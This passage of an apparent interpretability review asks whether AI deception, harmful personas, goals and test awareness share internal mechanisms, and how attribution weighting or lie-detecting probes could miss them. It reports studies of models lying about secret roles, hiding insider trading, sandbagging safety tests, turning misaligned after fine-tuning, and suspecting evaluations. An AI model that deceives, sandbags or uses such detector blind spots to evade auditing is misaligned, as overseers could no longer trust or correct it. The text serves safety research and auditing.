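Many kinds of refusal share at least a small core of latents. There is less evidence of a shared mechanism for deception or goal tracking, and a specificity weight can hide such a mechanism only if the model has one. If a model used the same units for every lie, the weight would discount them in a collection of lies and favour them in a large collection of ordinary queries, as it does with refusal. If each kind of lie had its own units, those units would stay near the top of the ranking in a mixed collection of lies.

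### Does a detector for one kind of lie catch others?

Most of the evidence comes from linear probes, which are classifiers that compute a weighted sum of a model's activations, using learned weights. Researchers train a probe on one kind of honest and deceptive answers, then test it on another kind. They usually report its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random lie above a random honest answer. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that scores below 0.5 ranks honest answers above lies more often than not.

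Much of this work builds on *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. The model is told to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, the same factual statement follows either instruction, and the probe learns to tell which instruction the model received. The probe doesn't use the last five tokens of the statement, so it can't simply learn whether the statement is true. Although it was trained only on simple facts, it scored above 0.96 in scenarios where a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. But it also flagged some completely honest answers, and such probes often flag fiction and role-play.

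Natarajan and colleagues got weaker results with this probe on Gemma 2 9B, using ten collections of answers. Its average score was 0.689, with scores ranging from 0.984 on straightforward lies to 0.374 on questions that pressure the model to misstate facts it knows. They then trained probes with dozens of other instruction pairs, including 16 aimed at particular types of deception, such as bluffing or white lies. The best single probe raised the average by only 0.032, while choosing the best type-specific probe for each collection raised it by 0.108.

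The second figure is inflated, because they chose the probes after seeing the results. When they chose the best probe on half of a collection, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. So different types of lie seem to need different detectors, though probably fewer than 16, since six of the type-specific probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, gave very similar scores to the same answers.

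How well the probes worked depended much more on the type of lie than on its subject. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance, and the choice of training facts only 2.5%. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. *Rift* notes that all its lies followed one template, so the probe may have learned the template instead of deception.

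Even a narrow mechanism can therefore be shared. Suppose a model has a mechanism that produces only flattering lies, but on every subject. In a collection of flattering lies about mathematics, medicine and history, its units would be on nearly every list, so the weight would discount them. They would keep much more of their score in a collection that mixed many types of lie.

### A general detector without shared units

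In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B on five types of true and false statement, ranging from definitions to ethics. Probes trained on any one type worked well on the others, but they failed almost completely on flattering lies, scoring about 0.55. In a flattering lie, the model gives the right answer to a science question but switches when a user who claims expertise prefers a wrong one. Some of this gap seems to come from the training that turns a base model into a chat model, because probes trained on ordinary truths scored 0.74 on flattering lies in the base version and 0.62 in the chat version.

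A probe trained on all the types at once did well on all of them, including the flattering lies. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction for truthfulness exists and that training on a single type can miss it. This is good evidence that poor transfer doesn't rule out a general direction, but such a direction doesn't require shared units. If flattering lies activate one neuron and invented facts activate another, a probe that adds the two activations will detect both kinds of lie. A specificity weight would discount neither neuron, because each responds to only one kind.

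It is also unclear whether the model uses the general direction. Ying and colleagues added directions to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B while it processed right and wrong answers to factual questions. Most type-specific directions made it favour the right answer slightly more, while the general direction had the opposite effect. If the model doesn't use a direction when it answers, attribution should not give high scores to the units along it, even before weighting by specificity. But the effects were small, and the questions tested knowledge rather than lying.

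*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent transfer figures. On Llama 3.3 70B, probes averaged 0.983 on the dataset they were trained on and 0.732 on five others, and 6 of the 30 combinations were worse than chance. The researchers also computed a direction without labelled lies, by having the model play deceptive and honest characters and taking the difference between the average activations in the two roles. This direction transferred at 0.916. It also beat ordinary probes on Mistral and Gemma models, but on Qwen2.5 72B it scored 0.453 against their 0.559.

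Two further results make the score of 0.916 less convincing as evidence of a general mechanism. In the hardest dataset, the model denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions that it can answer. Among replies with exactly the same wording, the direction separated these lies from honest denials with a score of 0.721, and the best random directions scored just as high. When that dataset was left out, a contrast between flattering and blunt characters, none of them deceptive, transferred slightly better than the contrast built from deceptive characters. What these lies share may be broader than deception, or may only accompany it.

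Probes can't show what causes a lie, so steering experiments are more useful here. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared lies that Llama 3.1 70B told on instruction with lies it told because a scenario gave it an incentive. The directions for the two settings had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrications and 0.44 for omissions, where chance would give about 0.01. Subtracting the instructed-fabrication direction made the model honest in 97% of the scenarios where it had fabricated without instruction, compared with 35% for random directions.

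This is the best evidence that different lies share part of their cause, although it comes from one model and few uninstructed fabrications. But the directions that steered best came from the last token of the prompt, and the directions for the two settings were almost unrelated there, with similarities of 0.05 and 0.01, measured in a slightly later layer than the ones Luikham steered. They could be separate mechanisms or separate routes into a shared one. If they are routes, a specificity weight might keep them and discount the shared mechanism.

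### Latents with "deception" in their labels

Analysts usually see a list of named latents, so it also matters whether any single latent represents deception. In *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), language models played a party game in which a player with a secret role is likely to lose if they admit it. All 38 models lied at least once. The researchers looked at latents in Gemma that automatic labelling had linked to deception. Those labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies, and only one latent, about secrecy, was reliably active.

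DeLeeuw and colleagues also adjusted more than 100 deception-related latents in Llama 3.3 70B, but the model kept lying about its role, although the same technique stopped it from mentioning bananas. They call these findings preliminary, and some models played only a few games. One possible explanation for the continued lying is that the latents' labels describe text *about* deception, such as a novel with a betrayal in it, which a model can process without deceiving anyone.

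Other studies show that SAE latents do carry information about lying. According to *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), a few latents switch on or off depending on whether the instructions call for truth or deception. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found that probes on SAE latents detect deception in Gemma 2 27B about as well as probes on ordinary activations, but mostly no better. The information may therefore be spread over many latents with unhelpful names. If so, an analyst would have trouble recognising deception in a list of latents even without a discount for low specificity.

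If there is a general mechanism for deception, it probably acts on a limited class of inputs. Adding ordinary queries would then raise its weight, as with refusal, provided the model is honest on most of them. But if nobody has elicited a lie, there would be nothing to weight, as with a hidden trigger.

### Personas that affect every answer

Some dispositions might affect everything a model writes. For example, fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) looked for its cause in OpenAI's GPT-4o.

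They gave the same 44 prompts to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and ranked 2.1 million SAE latents by how much their average activation rose. They then steered the model with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest was a "toxic persona" latent, which is most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

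The latent was also an early warning of misalignment. Its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, but the researchers' tests found no misaligned answers until the bad share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

This method compares two models on the same prompts, so it doesn't penalise a latent for being active on every prompt, whereas a specificity weight applied to the fine-tuned model alone would. If the toxic-persona latent were on the lists for all 44 prompts, QRNCA's inverse weight for it would be slightly negative. Wang and colleagues did not make such lists, but the latent's activation on a single prompt was enough to distinguish misaligned models from aligned ones, which suggests that it is active on many of the prompts.

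They knew which behaviour to look for and had the model from just before it went wrong, two advantages an auditor might not have. Knowing the behaviour may matter less than it seems, because the toxic-persona latent and three latents for sarcastic characters still ranked in the top 100 when they compared activations on the fine-tuning data instead of the test prompts. Having the earlier model matters more, because a disposition acquired before that point would be present in both versions. The toxic persona was also probably easier for an SAE to learn than a disposition present in all text, which would need a dense latent.

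Later work suggests that the finding extends beyond GPT-4o. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, made the same kind of comparison in four open models. They found that fine-tuning strengthened latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and that steering a single latent could misalign up to 62% of a model's answers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the relevant directions before fine-tuning had produced any misaligned model, which supports the idea that fine-tuning amplifies something already in the model.

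Persona vectors, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, come from comparing two prompts instead of two models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes the procedure for traits such as sycophancy. The same model answers the same questions twice, once with instructions to show the trait and once with instructions to be helpful. The vector is the difference between the model's average activations over the two sets of answers. As with a refusal direction, whatever the two sets share cancels out, including any part of the trait that persists under the helpful instructions.

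However, once researchers have a trait's vector, they can measure how strongly any answer points along it, even if every answer does. They can therefore detect a trait that is always active, provided someone has named it. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) uses persona vectors this way to audit open models for traits including evil, sycophancy and humour.

Persona vectors can also overlap in what they control. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), vectors for general roles, such as sceptic or judge, reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a purpose-built vector in a Gemma model and 98% as much in a Qwen model.

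A chat model's default persona is a better example of something that is always active. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links this persona to a single direction in a model's activations and reports that some conversations cause models to drift away from the persona. Like Haiku's features for a human-assistant conversation, the units that maintain the persona would probably get little weight in any collection of ordinary chats. To see the drift, an analyst would have to include conversations in which it happens.

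### Evidence that networks hold plans

The clearest causal evidence of a plan comes from a network that learned to play Sokoban by trial and error. In this game, a player pushes boxes around a small grid onto targets, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, for each square of the grid, whether the network would later step there and from which direction.

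They then edited the plan. In levels with a short and a long route, the network normally took the short one. The researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The network then took the long route in up to 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% when they added random vectors of the same size. When they edited the routes for pushing a box, the best result was 80.6%, compared with 4.1% with random vectors.

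An earlier study, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), found that such a network usually makes a better plan once the researchers stop interfering. The network is recurrent, so it passes an internal state from one step to the next. A transformer can't do this for long, because information moves up at least one layer each time it passes from an earlier token to a later one.

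In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) found that a language model can pursue a goal without carrying it forward. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder 32B lists of two to four programming tasks, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They identified 122 attention heads that encode the next task before the model starts to write it. When they copied the output of these heads from a Python program into a C++ program, the model carried out the copied task in C++ about 87% of the time.

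The model seems to keep looking up the goal in its instructions and comparing it with the code written so far. To test this, Sen Sharma and colleagues changed only what a larger set of 250 heads read from the instructions. The model switched to the task from the substituted instructions in about 94% of cases. Replacing the signals these heads use to search the instructions had the predicted effect 57% of the time, compared with 3% for random heads.

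These heads are the best candidates so far for a shared goal mechanism in a language model, and a specificity weight could easily discount them. A head on the attribution lists for nearly all of the 253 sets of programming tasks in the main dataset would have a weight close to zero. Nobody has published such lists for these heads, so it is unclear how many would be discounted. Ablation could also understate their importance, because blocking the 122 heads from reading the instructions did little harm, while blocking the 250 did a great deal.

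Sen Sharma and colleagues conclude that the model reuses the same heads for goals in very different domains, but their evidence is weaker outside programming. There, they mainly tested whether the heads' output could be turned into a description of the task, such as finding antonyms. The description was right 36% of the time across 39 simple tasks, and less than 20% of the time for some translation tasks. Even a correct description doesn't show that the model relies on these heads to pursue the goal.

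Other studies of language models show how large that gap can be. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) decoded a rough map, the goal's location and several planned moves from a 20-billion-parameter model navigating a grid. These results came from probing, without interventions. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found signs of planning at line breaks in three families of models, but Gemma 3 27B was the only model in which changing the activations there showed that the model was using them. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a probe predicted fairly well how committed an agent was to its next action, but steering at the same place produced the intended action only 3.6% of the time, no better than steering in a random direction.

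A specificity weight might also keep the contents of a plan while discounting the mechanism that makes plans. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) defines planning in terms of a latent that represents a particular later word and influences the words before it. Such a latent would appear on few lists, so the weight would favour it over heads that look up the next step of every task, which would appear on many. The analyst would learn what the model was about to do on each query but might not find the parts that make it follow instructions in general.

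So far the goals have come from the prompt or the rules of a game. A hidden goal that a model pursues across tasks is more worrying. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) planted hidden objectives in two models, such as promoting a fictional brand of mousse. Its method first removes what the model shares with a set of reference models, then compares prompts that trigger the objective with ordinary ones. The latent for the objective ranked first in every run. But the comparison was possible because each objective appeared only on certain prompts. It would not work for a goal active on every prompt, though none of these studies found one.

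### When nearly every prompt is a test

Test awareness may already be a shared mechanism in the collections that safety researchers use. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

The figure describes the model's behaviour and not its internal units, so any implication for attribution is an inference. Suppose one unit drives this suspicion and appears on the lists for 96 of 100 test prompts. Its inverse weight would be $\ln(100/97)$, or about 0.03, and QRNCA's 30% cut-off would delete it. An analyst tracing why the model behaved well would see the units specific to each scenario but miss one that may have influenced the model's behaviour in nearly all of them.

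Adding prompts from ordinary use would help only if the model rarely suspected a test there. If it suspected a test in half of them, the unit's weight would never rise above about 0.7, and the cut-off would still delete it. Comparing prompts the model takes for tests with prompts it takes for real use would work better, but only 4% of the cases in this evaluation could be used for the second group. Those cases may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as being shorter or less dangerous, and the comparison would pick up those differences too.
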